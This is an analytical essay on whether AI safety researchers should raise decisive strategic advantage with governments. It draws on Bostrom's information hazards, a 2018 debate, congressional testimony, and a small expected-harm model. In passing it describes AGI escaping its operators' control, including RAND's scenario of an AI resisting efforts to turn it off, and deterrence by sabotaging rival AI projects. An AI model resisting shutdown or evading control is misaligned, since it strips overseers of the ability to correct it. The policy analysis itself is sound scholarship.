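# The argument that silence about decisive advantage leaves AI security policy to hawks

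## Decisive advantage and the case for keeping quiet about it

A decisive strategic advantage, or decisive advantage, is a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals if it chose to. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the idea in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), where he asked whether one project could get so far ahead in artificial intelligence that nobody else could restrain it. People who work on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI from causing a catastrophe, disagree about whether to discuss this possibility with governments.

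Some researchers think security officials will conclude, with or without their help, that the first state to build very advanced AI will gain lasting superiority. In their view, staying quiet leaves the subject to people who care only about winning, whereas by speaking they can also warn about losing control of the technology and argue for cooperation between rivals. Others would rather not mention the advantage because they expect officials to remember it and forget the warnings.

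### From a short lead to a decisive one

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled humans across most intellectual work, and superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all of it. AGI might lead quickly to superintelligence if AI systems did the research that improves AI, because each improved system would speed up the work on its successor. Researchers call such a rapid rise an intelligence explosion.

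*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) draws on expert writing to reconstruct the argument that automating AI research leads to dominance. Once AI systems do most AI research, the supply of human experts no longer limits its pace. A shortage of chips or energy might, but proponents expect AI to ease that too, for instance by speeding up the design and production of better chips. The first actor to pass this point pulls ahead of the rest. It then turns its lead in AI into a military lead, with capabilities such as cyberattacks that disable an enemy's means of retaliation, missile defences that undo nuclear deterrence, and large, closely coordinated drone swarms. Eventually it can neutralise its opponents with little loss to itself and stop their AI programmes by force or threat.

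A lead of months could matter if AGI speeds up research. Suppose one state builds AGI six months before its rival, and its research then runs at ten times the normal pace. By the time the rival builds AGI, the leader has made progress that would have taken 6 × 10 = 60 months at the old pace, so it is five years ahead. If the rival's research then speeds up tenfold too, the gap stays at five years' worth of progress. It widens only if the leader's systems keep raising the pace.

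The result depends heavily on the inputs. A threefold speed-up yields eighteen months instead of five years, and a rival that steals the leader's first AGI after one month trails by ten months' worth of progress instead of sixty. Leaks therefore matter a great deal. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, an essay on whether even gradual progress could produce a decisive advantage, explains that no country gained one in the Industrial Revolution because spies had decades to steal ideas from a whole economy. A single AI company, the essay argues, might hoard its ideas for the few months or years that count.

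Whether a group gains a decisive advantage also depends on its starting size. In an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter, opened by KatjaGrace (2014) in *Superintelligence 7*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano pointed out that a team with a billion-dollar budget could become 10,000 times more productive and still command only a modest fraction of world output. A thousandfold gain would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. Christiano agreed with Bostrom that a very fast change in capability would give someone a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised everyone else, but otherwise he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. A great power starts from a much larger base than a company does, which is one reason decisive advantage interests people who think about states.

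In the same discussion, one reader suggested that the United States held something like a decisive advantage in 1945, when it alone had atomic bombs, and declined to use it against the Soviet Union. Another doubted that a few bombs would have been enough, given that the Soviet Union had just survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry to Germany.

Weisiger (2025) raised a similar doubt in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper for Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania's centre for global affairs. He argued that the military advantages of AGI are easy to overstate and that the gains from being first are smaller than they look. Opponents in war avoid being predictable, so even a perfect strategist loses some of the time. Superhuman hacking cannot reliably reach a system that has no connection to a network. Each innovation leads to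 countermeasures, as drones in Ukraine led to jammers and netting, and armies must constantly replace what the enemy destroys. Nuclear weapons are easier to hide than to find, and one that gets through can do intolerable damage, so Weisiger could hardly imagine rational leaders attempting a disarming strike. Military victory also does not ensure political control, as Afghanistan and Iraq showed. These arguments draw on past wars, and a proponent of decisive advantage would answer that none of those wars offers a precedent for five years' worth of research in six months. Still, the arguments show how much has to go right before a lead in AI becomes power over a nuclear-armed rival.

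### Belief, and who holds it

Weisiger qualified his reassurance by warning that the pursuit of military AI will destabilise politics if leaders believe the larger claims. Karl Mueller, a contributor to Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), stressed the same point. A state that fears its rival is close to a disarming first strike may attack to prevent it, even if such a strike is technically impossible. What researchers tell governments about decisive advantage could therefore have consequences whether or not the idea is correct.

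These governments act through their security institutions, meaning defence ministries, armed forces, intelligence agencies, national security staffs, and the legislative committees that direct and fund them. Hawks are people who treat AI mainly as a contest with a rival state and put winning ahead of restraint. The two groups only partly overlap, since a defence official may want strict limits on AI and a company executive with no government post may be a hawk.

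Hawks tend to hold what may be called the prize view: that the first state to build AGI will gain a decisive advantage, and that a state should therefore race to build it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, stated the forecast of decisive advantage without qualification in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, and Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors discussed the same prospect in *Superintelligence Strategy*. But a person can accept the forecast and still reject the race. Amadori and colleagues found that experts who expect AI to dominate the world on its operators' behalf and experts who expect it to destroy humanity largely agree about how fast AI will advance and how capable it will become. They disagree about loss of control, meaning whether AI systems will act against their operators' intent in ways that the operators cannot reliably stop or correct.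 Those who expect loss of control see no benefit to the state that wins the race.

Another worry is that once security institutions take up AI, it may become securitised, meaning that people come to treat it as a security threat that justifies exceptional measures. These might include secrecy, emergency spending or state control of laboratories. Some of these measures could make AI safer, but they could equally speed up a race to build it, and researchers who had helped start the process would have little say in the outcome.

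### Attention as a hazard

Bostrom (2011) had already named this kind of worry in *Information Hazards*, before he wrote *Superintelligence*. He defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The danger can lie in specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, or in a general idea. For example, a capable state that learns only that a fission bomb is possible can conclude that building one is worth the effort.

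The case for silence about decisive advantage relies on what Bostrom called an attention hazard, in which drawing attention to information that is already public causes harm. Someone who wants to do damage has to search among many possible methods, and an expert who dwells on the most potent ones shortens that search. Bostrom wrote that further discussion of a published idea can still do harm because it makes the idea more salient.

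Applied to security policy, the reasoning is roughly as follows. A defence ministry hears about hundreds of uses for AI, from logistics to targeting, and about many other technologies, mostly from people with something to sell. If researchers with nothing to sell single out building AGI first as the project that could settle the contest between great powers, they may move it from a low priority to the top one, even if officials learn nothing new.

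Bostrom confined his definition to true information, but if Weisiger is right that the advantage is mostly illusory, researchers who promote it mislead officials as well as excite them, which strengthens the case for silence. Bostrom also warned that clumsy suppression backfires, because an adversary who notices the attempt infers that the idea is valuable. Safety researchers would invite that inference if they visibly agreed never to mention decisive advantage, but might not if each quietly avoided the subject.

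A message from inside al-Qaeda is a concrete case of attention doing harm. René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna quote it and trace its origin in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*. After the American-led intervention in Afghanistan in 2001, the journalist Alan Cullison bought two computers in Kabul that the seller said were stolen from the office of Muhammad Atif, al-Qaeda's military chief. They held a message of 15 April 1999 in which Ayman al-Zawahiri reported to Atif on a book about chemical and biological weapons. Despite the extreme danger of such weapons, al-Zawahiri wrote, al-Qaeda had noticed them only after "the enemy drew our attention to them". Its enemies had kept saying how worried they were that anyone could make such weapons from ordinary materials. Pita and Gunaratna mention a possible source for his remark. In November 1997 the American defence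 secretary, William Cohen, held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said that the same quantity of anthrax spores, spread over Washington, would kill half the city's people.

The arms-control scholar Milton Leitenberg (2006) concluded from the message that exaggerated talk of bioterrorism was almost certainly the single major factor in provoking terrorist interest in biological weapons. However, George Tenet, who directed the CIA at the time, traced al-Qaeda's interest to the cult Aum Shinrikyo's nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Al-Qaeda's formal structure had included a committee on weapons of mass destruction since the early 1990s, and Osama bin Laden declared their acquisition a religious duty in 1998. According to the Long War Journal (2005), Abu Khabab, whom al-Qaeda chose to run the new programme, had been doing such work independently before al-Zawahiri wrote.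 The message is therefore good evidence that public warnings helped to steer one senior figure towards a particular weapon, but poor evidence that they created the interest.

The interest also led to little. Al-Qaeda started the programme with between $2,000 and $4,000. Its first scientist, a Pakistani microbiologist, failed to obtain a dangerous strain of anthrax and complained about money until al-Zawahiri dismissed him. His successor abandoned a laboratory in Kandahar when the intervention began. Peter Bergen (CTC Sentinel, 2026) found that over the next two decades terrorists still produced only crude weapons of low lethality, because the barriers to anything better were so high. He thinks that AI and synthetic biology may now lower those barriers. Al-Qaeda's failure offers little reassurance about governments, because a great power that focused on AGI would have the money, staff and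 laboratories that al-Qaeda lacked.

### The 2018 workshop

In *The Role of Existing Institutions in AI Strategy* (2018), safety researchers Jade Leung and Seth Baum debated whether people concerned with long-term AI risk should actively engage the national security and defence parts of the American government. They spoke publicly at Effective Altruism Global, a conference of the effective altruism movement, which tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. Leung worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford on how large technology firms relate to the security and defence parts of the American and Chinese governments. Baum came from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, and talked regularly with officials in Washington, often about nuclear weapons.

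Baum began with an argument against engagement that he had heard from others and doubted. It held that officials who were told "AI could take over the world and kill everyone" might hear only the first half and go on to do harmful things. Baum said that officials who worked on AI had already heard the idea, since it had been in the headlines for years, and that Leung's own institute had caused some of those headlines. Anyone troubled by officials' awareness of runaway AI, he said, might as well ask whether publishing *Superintelligence* had been a good thing. Leung then polled the audience on that question.

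In the same answer, Baum conceded that researchers could strengthen an idea officials already had, "and that can matter", as Bostrom's concept of attention hazard would predict. Although he doubted the argument for silence, he did not usually raise superintelligence with officials himself. They thought it would never arrive or was too far off to concern busy people focused on the near term, and he expected them to dismiss him along with the idea. He instead urged them to be careful about AI that acts unpredictably and causes unintended harm. This advice applied to self-driving cars and autonomous weapons that already existed, and officials readily accepted it.

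Leung wanted much more caution. She thought a small amount of engagement could be useful, but she saw a large potential for doing wrong. She traced the disagreement among her colleagues to two assumptions. The first was about how competent security institutions were. If they could neither build advanced AI nor take control of it, exciting them about its power would do little damage. She suspected that they were more capable than people thought, and preferred to plan on that basis even if she was wrong. The second was about whether they could absorb a story about long-term risk or would turn whatever they heard into a search for unilateral military advantage. She knew of many cases where they had sought advantage, but no precedent for their absorbing such a story.

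The danger she described arises only if both assumptions hold. An eager but incapable institution would pursue AGI and fail, and a capable one that took the risk seriously would be an ally. Baum addressed the second assumption by saying that members of security communities, even within one country, differ in technical skill, ideology and appetite for such conversations, so he advised getting to know people before bringing them delicate messages. He recommended starting with the nuclear weapons community, because its members are used to thinking about improbable disasters. The United States was developing a bomber that could fly without a crew, yet he expected the air force to keep a human aboard on nuclear missions in case something went wrong. He thought this community was already half persuaded that a machine might not do what its owners want.

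An audience member who had studied in Washington asked whether a message could reach thoughtful officials without also reaching belligerent ones. Leung doubted that researchers could choose their listeners, or that a message would reach a decision-maker intact. But she thought warnings about risk were safe to give, because the wrong people would ignore them, and that technical detail about what AI can and cannot do was generally good to share. She even favoured publishing measurements of progress in algorithms and hardware, which she thought the security agencies could gather anyway. Baum agreed that the intelligence community would get any such information it wanted, and said that how it was interpreted deserved more care.

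The more cautious of the two speakers was thus willing to tell officials a good deal, while the one who favoured engagement left out the subject that made it controversial. A researcher can brief a defence ministry every month on unreliable weapons, accidents and loss of control and still be silent about decisive advantage, as long as the briefings never mention what the first state to build AGI might gain. Engagement here means raising that subject together with the safety concerns, either with security institutions or in writing meant for them. Baum's practical reason for avoiding the subject held only while officials found superintelligence far-fetched. Once they take superintelligence seriously, a researcher who still avoids discussing decisive advantage has to rely on a fear that Baum had discounted, that officials will hear about the advantage and ignore the safety concerns.

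## The argument for speaking, premise by premise

The argument for speaking applies to officials who already take superintelligence seriously, or who soon will. It has four premises:

1. Security institutions will adopt the prize view whether or not safety researchers discuss decisive advantage with them.
2. If safety researchers stay silent, the version that these institutions adopt will lack any concern about loss of control or any interest in cooperating with rivals.
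3. Researchers who engage can attach those concerns to the idea.
4. The benefit of attaching them outweighs whatever engagement does to spread or strengthen the prize view.

The conclusion needs all four premises. Someone who expects officials to adopt the prize view eventually, and thinks researchers could soften it, might still choose silence because speaking would lead officials to adopt it several years sooner. Someone else might expect officials to hear about loss of control from journalists or AI companies, in which case researchers would add little by raising it.

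### What the defenders assert

Daniel Kokotajlo, who once researched AI governance at OpenAI, co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of how AI might doom humanity within a few years while the United States and China compete to build it. In a 2025 interview, *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)* on jasmi.news, Jasmine Sun asked him whether such stories are self-fulfilling. He said he was seriously worried about this. AI companies might use *AI 2027* to raise money and cite it when they cut corners on safety, saying that China or a less careful competitor would otherwise win.

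He gave two replies. First, he said the companies would only be rationalising what they already wanted to do. Without *AI 2027* they would "point to other things" and reach the same conclusion, so he doubted it made much difference to their fundraising or behaviour. Second, he thought the benefits were well worth the risk, because the more people thought about where AI was heading, the more they would notice the dangers and steer away. He compared silence to warning bus passengers of a cliff ahead, then asking them to keep quiet in case the driver sped up. He said he would feel silly doing that, and thought the best hope was to get the driver to brake. He added that the worry still kept him up at night a bit.

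Kokotajlo's reply about excuses is a version of the first premise, but he was talking about companies. A company whose business is building AGI has already chosen to race and needs only a justification. An argument about decisive advantage might persuade a defence ministry to race when it would otherwise have kept spending its money on ships and aircraft. His reply applies to security institutions only if they already want to race.

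Kokotajlo's remarks about the benefits assert the fourth premise and in one way go further than the third. He wanted people to turn away from the race altogether, which would be better than a race with warnings attached. He did not say what the driver would hear if people like him kept quiet. The image also omits any reason to accelerate. An official who holds the prize view sees something worth having on the far side and thinks the bus can jump the gap. Warning that official about the cliff helps only if it makes them doubt the bus can make the jump.

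Seth Herd, who writes about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, argued in March 2025 that the first premise holds for governments. He expected elected officials to be slow to see what AGI could do. He thought national security thinkers were more farsighted and watched the balance of power more closely, so they would recognise AGI as a route to power, as states once did with nuclear weapons. He also thought the state that held the first self-improving AGI might make itself permanently secure and dictate terms to everyone else. Officials who believed this could act without nationalising anything. A few of them could visit each laboratory, ask to follow its progress informally, and mention the laws that already restrict exports of technology with military uses.

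Herd treated alerting governments to the power of controlled AGI as a separate project from alerting them to the danger of AGI that escapes control, whereas the third premise joins the two. He doubted that governments would act on the danger out of moral duty, and put his hope in their self-interest. He reasoned that a state that sees AGI as a source of power will try to stop others from getting it, and that fewer projects mean fewer chances for one of them to go wrong. The United States and China might even enforce such limits together, as the nuclear powers did with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On this reasoning, officials could do some good even if they never took in the warning about AGI's danger. But Herd also thought that government control could make the race more hostile and put dangerous people in charge of AGI. He was unsure whether researchers should encourage such control, so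 he left the fourth premise open, and he did not claim that silence would leave the subject to hawks.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, came closer to stating the whole argument. In *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), a podcast interview, he explained why he and two co-authors had just published a strategy for superintelligence. He said AI was improving so fast that it might become much more prominent within months, and he wanted "at least something lying around" when people asked what to do. He expected a growing number of important decision-makers to join what his co-author Eric Schmidt calls the San Francisco school, which holds that AI is very powerful and that huge waves of automation may come this decade. He said the leading strategy until then had been a Manhattan Project in which the United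 States builds superintelligence first and tells other countries what to do.

Hendrycks held that officials would come to believe in very powerful AI, that a plan for monopoly was already available to them, and that safety researchers could prepare a better one in advance. He had spent part of the previous week explaining his own plan to people in Washington. He did not discuss whether such briefings might lead officials to believe in very powerful AI sooner, a risk that any assessment of the fourth premise has to include.

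Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, later put the first premise more bluntly: "National security establishments will be aware of the stakes." They argued that intelligence agencies need little excuse to spy on a rival's AI projects, and cyber commands need little excuse to prepare attacks on its data centres, because this is their job even when the stakes are low. They added that many American analysts already knew the strategic case and that Chinese analysts should be assumed to know it too. They gave no evidence for the claim about American analysts, and the point about agencies' ordinary duties shows only that they will watch AI closely, which they can do without concluding that the first state to build AGI wins. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* has the same gap. It describes global AI leadership as a strategic imperative for both Beijing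 and Washington, but a government may want to lead in AI, as in aircraft, without expecting the lead to bring a lasting, decisive advantage.

### How engaged writers pair advantage with warning

Writers who address security institutions have combined claims about decisive advantage with warnings in quite different ways, some of which give officials more reason for restraint than others.

In *Situational Awareness*, his 2024 essay series, Leopold Aschenbrenner treated the lead as the main safety measure. His example was the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be equally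 decisive, and that months might be enough if an intelligence explosion was rapid. He did not expect nuclear weapons to save the side that was behind, because better sensors could find submarines and swarms of mouse-sized drones could sabotage missiles on the ground.

His warning about losing control of AI follows from the same forecast. He expected extreme safety risks during an intelligence explosion and thought the leader might have to pause for six months partway through, or spend a large share of its computing power on making its systems trustworthy. A country two years ahead could do either and still lead, but one only two months ahead would have no margin and would almost certainly race on. He therefore gave officials who fear loss of control the same advice as those who simply want to win, which is to extend the lead.

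Aschenbrenner called the hope for an international safety treaty "fanciful", at least early on. He argued that any government that takes AGI seriously enough to fear it will also see that a lag of a few months could become permanent. Cheating on an AI treaty might give a state a decisive advantage, whereas nuclear arms control in the 1980s left each superpower with thousands of warheads, so a state that cheated and built more would have gained little. He would offer China a deal once it was clear that the United States would win. America would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, in exchange for safety rules and limits on its spread.

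Aschenbrenner therefore linked both concerns to the forecast of advantage, but neither restrains anyone until the race is nearly over. A lead also improves safety only if the leader gives up some of it to work on safety. A government that accepted his account of how much a few months' lead matters would have a strong reason not to give up any of it.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) shared much of his forecast but rejected the race. Schmidt had run Google, and Alexandr Wang was chief executive of Scale AI. They distinguished two levels of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries without upsetting nuclear deterrence, for instance with a cyberweapon that destroys critical infrastructure. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could also defeat nuclear deterrence, and its rivals would survive only if it let them.

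Hendrycks and colleagues warned about the step that would produce the monopoly, which they called an intelligence recursion, where AI systems carry out AI research with no people involved. They imagined 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at about 100 times human pace. Safeguards for today's systems are only partly reliable, and nobody can rehearse the later stages of a recursion at full scale without risking disaster. They concluded that if people start one at full speed, "losing control is highly likely and the default". They feared that officials would accept a double-digit chance of this rather than fall behind a rival. By comparison, they noted, when Manhattan Project scientists worried that the first atomic device might ignite the atmosphere, the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million.

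Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a rival has reason to stop a recursion whether it goes well or badly, because the AI would endanger every state if it escaped control and every state except its owners' if it obeyed them. They therefore opposed the Manhattan Project for superintelligence suggested by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. They argued that satellites would easily spot the site and that China would not wait for the result. They also dismissed a voluntary pause, because armed forces want the same capabilities that would trigger one and no state could check that the others had stopped.

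They proposed replacing both with deterrence by sabotage, which they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state that saw a rival bidding for monopoly would begin with espionage and covert tampering, then move to open cyberattacks and, in the extreme, strikes on data centres. States would agree in advance what each step meant and build their data centres far from cities. The threat of sabotage would give a state a reason to let others inspect its facilities. Hendrycks and Khoja later argued that this threat could lead to cooperation, because it would make rivals willing to accept verification and would help enforce any agreement they reached.

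In this scheme, the warning about loss of control gives officials another reason not to race, but the rest of the scheme doesn't depend on it. A rival's obedient superintelligence is enough to justify sabotage, so an official who thought loss of control was nonsense could adopt all the threats and take no interest in making AI safer at home. Critics add that plans for sabotage could cause the conflict they are meant to prevent.

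Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND, an American policy research organisation, made more cautious claims about the prize. Mitre presented their analysis to the cybersecurity subcommittee of the Senate Armed Services Committee on 25 March 2025. He asked what the government would do if a leading laboratory announced that its next model could match a million of the best programmers at the touch of a button. AGI, according to Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, poses five problems:

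- **Wonder weapons.** AGI might suddenly give its first owner a decisive weapon, such as a cyberattack so thorough that the victim cannot strike back in cyberspace.
- **Systemic shifts.** AGI might change what wins wars, for example by favouring those who search over those who hide, or large numbers over precision.
- **Empowered nonexperts.** AGI might coach people without training through the steps of making dangerous weapons.
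- **Artificial entities.** AGI might act as an independent party in the world, at odds with its designers' intentions, and in the extreme case resist their efforts to turn it off.
- **Instability.** States and companies that race for AGI might start a conflict through fear or miscalculation.

The senators thus heard about a possible first-mover advantage and a reason to doubt the value of being first. Mitre told them that, in the history of military innovation, adopting a technology has mattered more than making the breakthrough. Like Weisiger and Mueller, he also warned that governments' beliefs about first-mover advantage could matter as much as the technology itself. His written testimony described the danger from rivalry but did not propose a treaty or talks.

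Mitre told RAND in an interview that he and Predd took up the subject because technologists sounding the alarm were "a little out of their depth" on national security, while many people in national security did not know where the technology might be going. He wanted any strategy to consider all five problems rather than over-optimise for one. A Manhattan Project makes sense if the only aim is an American lead, but it might spur China to race. A moratorium addresses the risk of a rogue AI but might let China pull ahead and turn the technology into a weapon. This is a version of the second premise in which the lopsided strategy might come from hawks or from people who think only about loss of control.

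Readers of a list of five problems can still choose which ones to act on. In a video that accompanied the testimony, Mitre advised the government to look for possible pathways to a wonder weapon and to prepare plans for contingencies such as loss of control. An institution could search for the weapon without ever writing the plans. The Washington Times (2025) opened its report of the hearing with the wonder weapons, though this is only slight evidence of how senators took the testimony. RAND has continued to work on the subject, and *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) includes among its aims a global security architecture that keeps competing actors reasonably stable.

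Mark Beall, who has worked in the Pentagon, tried to separate the desire to win from the danger of losing control. In *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, a talk to an audience that included AI researchers, Beall (2025) described two races. One was the familiar contest with China for economic and military supremacy. The other was the race to superintelligence, in which humanity competes against time and its own creations. He said that confusing them "invites catastrophe". He wanted America to dominate the contest with China through export controls, faster military adoption of AI and fewer bureaucratic barriers.

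Beall was as emphatic about advantage as Aschenbrenner, and equally emphatic about control. He said that AGI could give a country a decisive and potentially permanent strategic advantage, and that nations would be more tempted by preventive war as they realised this. He also said that no army could defeat an escaped superintelligence, so he called for alignment research funded on the scale of the Manhattan Project and for shutdown mechanisms that a superhuman system could not override. He thought the United States probably needed a "grand bargain" with China and an AGI treaty, because neither country knew how to build advanced AI that it could reliably steer.

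In June 2025 Beall presented a slightly changed version of his two-race argument to the House of Representatives' select committee on the Chinese Communist Party. Beall (2025) again recommended beating China commercially and militarily, and told members that the superintelligence race "cannot be won – only survived". But he now proposed a "narrow bilateral dialogue" instead of a grand bargain, and said that America "may need" a treaty if it could arrange suitable verification. His written statement also left out the permanent advantage and the money for alignment research. He kept the warning about superintelligence and the opening to China, although the committee had little reason to welcome an opening to China.

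Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told the same committee that the United States could win the race to build powerful AI. He said winning was "necessary but not sufficient" because America also had to get safety right (Clark, 2025, *Testimony of Jack Clark*). Clark meant a major advance on current systems, which may fall short of what Beall meant by superintelligence, so the two did not flatly contradict each other. Still, a member who wanted to race could take Clark's statement as permission, but not Beall's. Both witnesses raised a safety concern alongside competition with China, but only Beall's concern was a reason not to run one of the races.

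Part of Beall's earlier talk is awkward for the argument he was helping to make. He recalled that many people, including some in his audience, had until recently thought it dangerous to talk to Washington about AGI, calling it an information hazard. As a result, he said, many officials were unaware that AGI might arrive soon, or discounted the possibility. If he was right, speaking can make a difference, but silence had made one too, because some officials had not reached the idea by themselves, contrary to the first premise. Two months earlier, Hendrycks had given a different picture. He told Frazier and colleagues that many key people on the previous administration's National Security Council roughly belonged to the San Francisco school, while Congress was further behind. Both accounts could be true of different parts of the government, in which case researchers who speak to Congress take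 a larger risk of spreading the idea than those who speak to the White House.

### How much depends on the first premise

A small calculation shows how far the conclusion depends on what officials would believe anyway. The model is illustrative, and its numbers come from no study. Let *P* be the chance that security institutions adopt the prize view and *H* the harm that follows if they do. Let *a* be the chance that safety concerns come attached to it, and *R* the amount of harm that those concerns then remove. The expected harm is:

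Expected harm = *P* × (*H* − *aR*)

Suppose that *H* is 10 and *R* is 5, so attached concerns halve the harm. Under silence, suppose the concerns have a 0.1 chance of being attached, because a few officials will think of them unaided, and that engagement raises this chance to 0.3. If institutions adopt the prize view, the expected harm is 10 − 0.1 × 5 = 9.5 under silence and 10 − 0.3 × 5 = 8.5 under engagement. Engagement therefore reduces the expected harm by about a tenth, as long as it doesn't change *P*.

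If engagement also raises *P*, it is still the better choice as long as the new *P* times 8.5 is less than the old *P* times 9.5. Since 9.5 ÷ 8.5 is about 1.12, engagement can raise *P* by a little under 12 per cent of its value before it does more harm than good. How many percentage points that is depends on the starting value of *P*.

| *P* under silence | Expected harm under silence | Engagement is better if it keeps *P* below |
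|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1.90 | 0.224 |
| 0.50 | 4.75 | 0.559 |
| 0.80 | 7.60 | 0.894 |
| 0.90 | 8.55 | no limit |

If officials have a 0.2 chance of adopting the prize view unaided, researchers who raise it by three percentage points make things worse. At 0.5, they can raise it by almost six points before making things worse. Above about 0.895 (8.5 ÷ 9.5), no increase in *P* can make things worse, because even certainty would produce an expected harm of only 8.5.

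The argument therefore depends mostly on the first premise. If officials are certain to adopt the prize view, the fourth premise needs no separate defence. Any improvement in *a*, even from 0.10 to 0.11, makes speaking the better choice, because researchers can't raise *P* any further by speaking. If officials are only likely to adopt it, a defender of the argument has to estimate how much engagement changes their minds, and Kokotajlo, Herd and Hendrycks offered no such estimate for security institutions.

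The other premises matter more when officials are less certain to adopt the prize view unaided. If researchers were so persuasive that *a* rose to 0.9, the harm would fall to 5.5, and engagement could raise *P* by up to 73 per cent of its value and still do less harm than silence. But if officials would hear about loss of control from other people anyway, *a* might already be 0.25 under silence, and engagement might raise it only to 0.3. Engagement could then raise *P* by no more than about 3 per cent of its value. A defender who doubts that officials will adopt the prize view unaided therefore needs to be confident that they will listen to warnings and that nobody else will deliver them.

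The model also leaves out some of what the defenders hope for. Kokotajlo wanted people to slow down, and Beall told Congress that nobody could win the race to superintelligence. If either message persuaded officials, *P* would fall, and speaking would be better on both counts. The model also assigns no harm to cases where officials reject the prize view, although companies might race to build AGI without them.

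Its most serious omission is how early and how strongly institutions hold the prize view, since *P* measures only whether they adopt it. An intelligence agency that concludes in 2035 that AGI may bring a large advantage counts the same as one that concludes in 2026 that the country must build it at any cost. Suppose that adoption is certain, so engagement cannot raise *P*, but that hearing the case from respected researchers makes officials start sooner or spend more, raising *H* from 10 to 11. The expected harm under engagement is then 11 − 0.3 × 5 = 9.5, the same as under silence. If *H* rises any further, speaking does more harm than good, even though officials would have reached the same belief without it.

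An earlier start by governments is not necessarily harmful. Herd hoped they would act while there were still few enough AGI projects to contain, and for that purpose the danger is that officials recognize the issue too late. But if nobody yet knows how to keep a superintelligence under control, a government that starts racing five years sooner gives researchers five fewer years to learn how.

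## Would security institutions reach the prize view without safety researchers?

People who say that officials will adopt the prize view anyway often conflate three claims: that officials want their country to lead in AI, that they think the first state to build AGI would gain a decisive advantage, and that they came to think so without help from anyone who writes about AI safety. A government may want to lead in AI only because it expects AI to make money and improve its weapons. And if an official learnt about decisive advantage from a safety researcher's book, the belief does not show that others would have thought of it unaided.

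### Early interest in leading

Governments were competing over AI well before most safety researchers had anything to do with them. In July 2017, China's State Council published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* pointed out in November 2024 that the plan's targets were those of an ordinary industrial policy. China wanted an AI industry worth one trillion yuan by 2030, or about $190 billion in 2024 dollars. One forecast for that year put the American market at $224 billion and the world market at $827 billion. The State Council also wanted more comprehensive laws and ethical norms for AI by then.

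Chinese policy has mostly kept to this course. According to Transformer's 2026 article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the country's main AI strategy aims to spread AI through existing industries and never mentions AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan released in March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. China's top economic planning body has compared AI with the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Beijing has made no concerted effort to centralise the country's computing power, as a serious state AGI project would require. China might have a secret programme, but Hendrycks and his co-authors thought that satellites would easily spot an American one, and a Chinese one would presumably be no easier to hide.

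Vladimir Putin sounded closer to the prize view in September 2017, when he told Russian students that whoever led in AI would rule the world. But he was talking about AI in general, and he added that nobody should have a monopoly on it. One remark to students is also weak evidence of what Russia's armed forces believed.

In the United States, China's plan alarmed technology companies and the defence establishment. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by Eric Schmidt, warned in 2021 that the country was underprepared. It called for more federal research money, a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI, and tighter export controls on chip-making equipment. A government might do all of this without expecting anyone to build AGI. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

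### How decisive advantage reached the White House

American officials first heard about a race to AGI from a company. In 2017, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer recounts, Sam Altman of OpenAI told intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. Hearing the idea evidently did not convince everyone, since one of the officials later concluded that it was just a sales pitch.

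The idea gained more support under President Biden. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, senior members of the administration grew more worried about AGI. Transformer describes how three ideas then became popular in American policy circles: that AGI was imminent, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever built it first would gain a decisive strategic advantage. The administration concentrated on slowing China down by restricting its supply of advanced chips.

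This is the clearest case of officials holding something like the prize view, and safety researchers had an obvious route to them. The phrase "decisive strategic advantage" came from Bostrom. Jason Matheny researched existential risk at the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, before he worked for Schmidt's commission. WIRED traced the chip controls of October 2022 to Matheny and several others whose careers overlapped at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank, and in the White House science office. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophic risks, funded that think tank, RAND, and fellowships that placed AI specialists in Congress and federal agencies.

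These connections don't prove that safety writing caused the policy. The chip controls came a month before ChatGPT, and a government might deny China advanced chips simply to hold back its armed forces. The Transformer article also summarised a paper its writer had co-written against the race narrative, so she had a reason to stress how particular people had spread it. She disclosed that Open Philanthropy, now renamed, is Transformer's main funder. Even so, the Biden administration isn't a clean example of officials reaching the idea by themselves.

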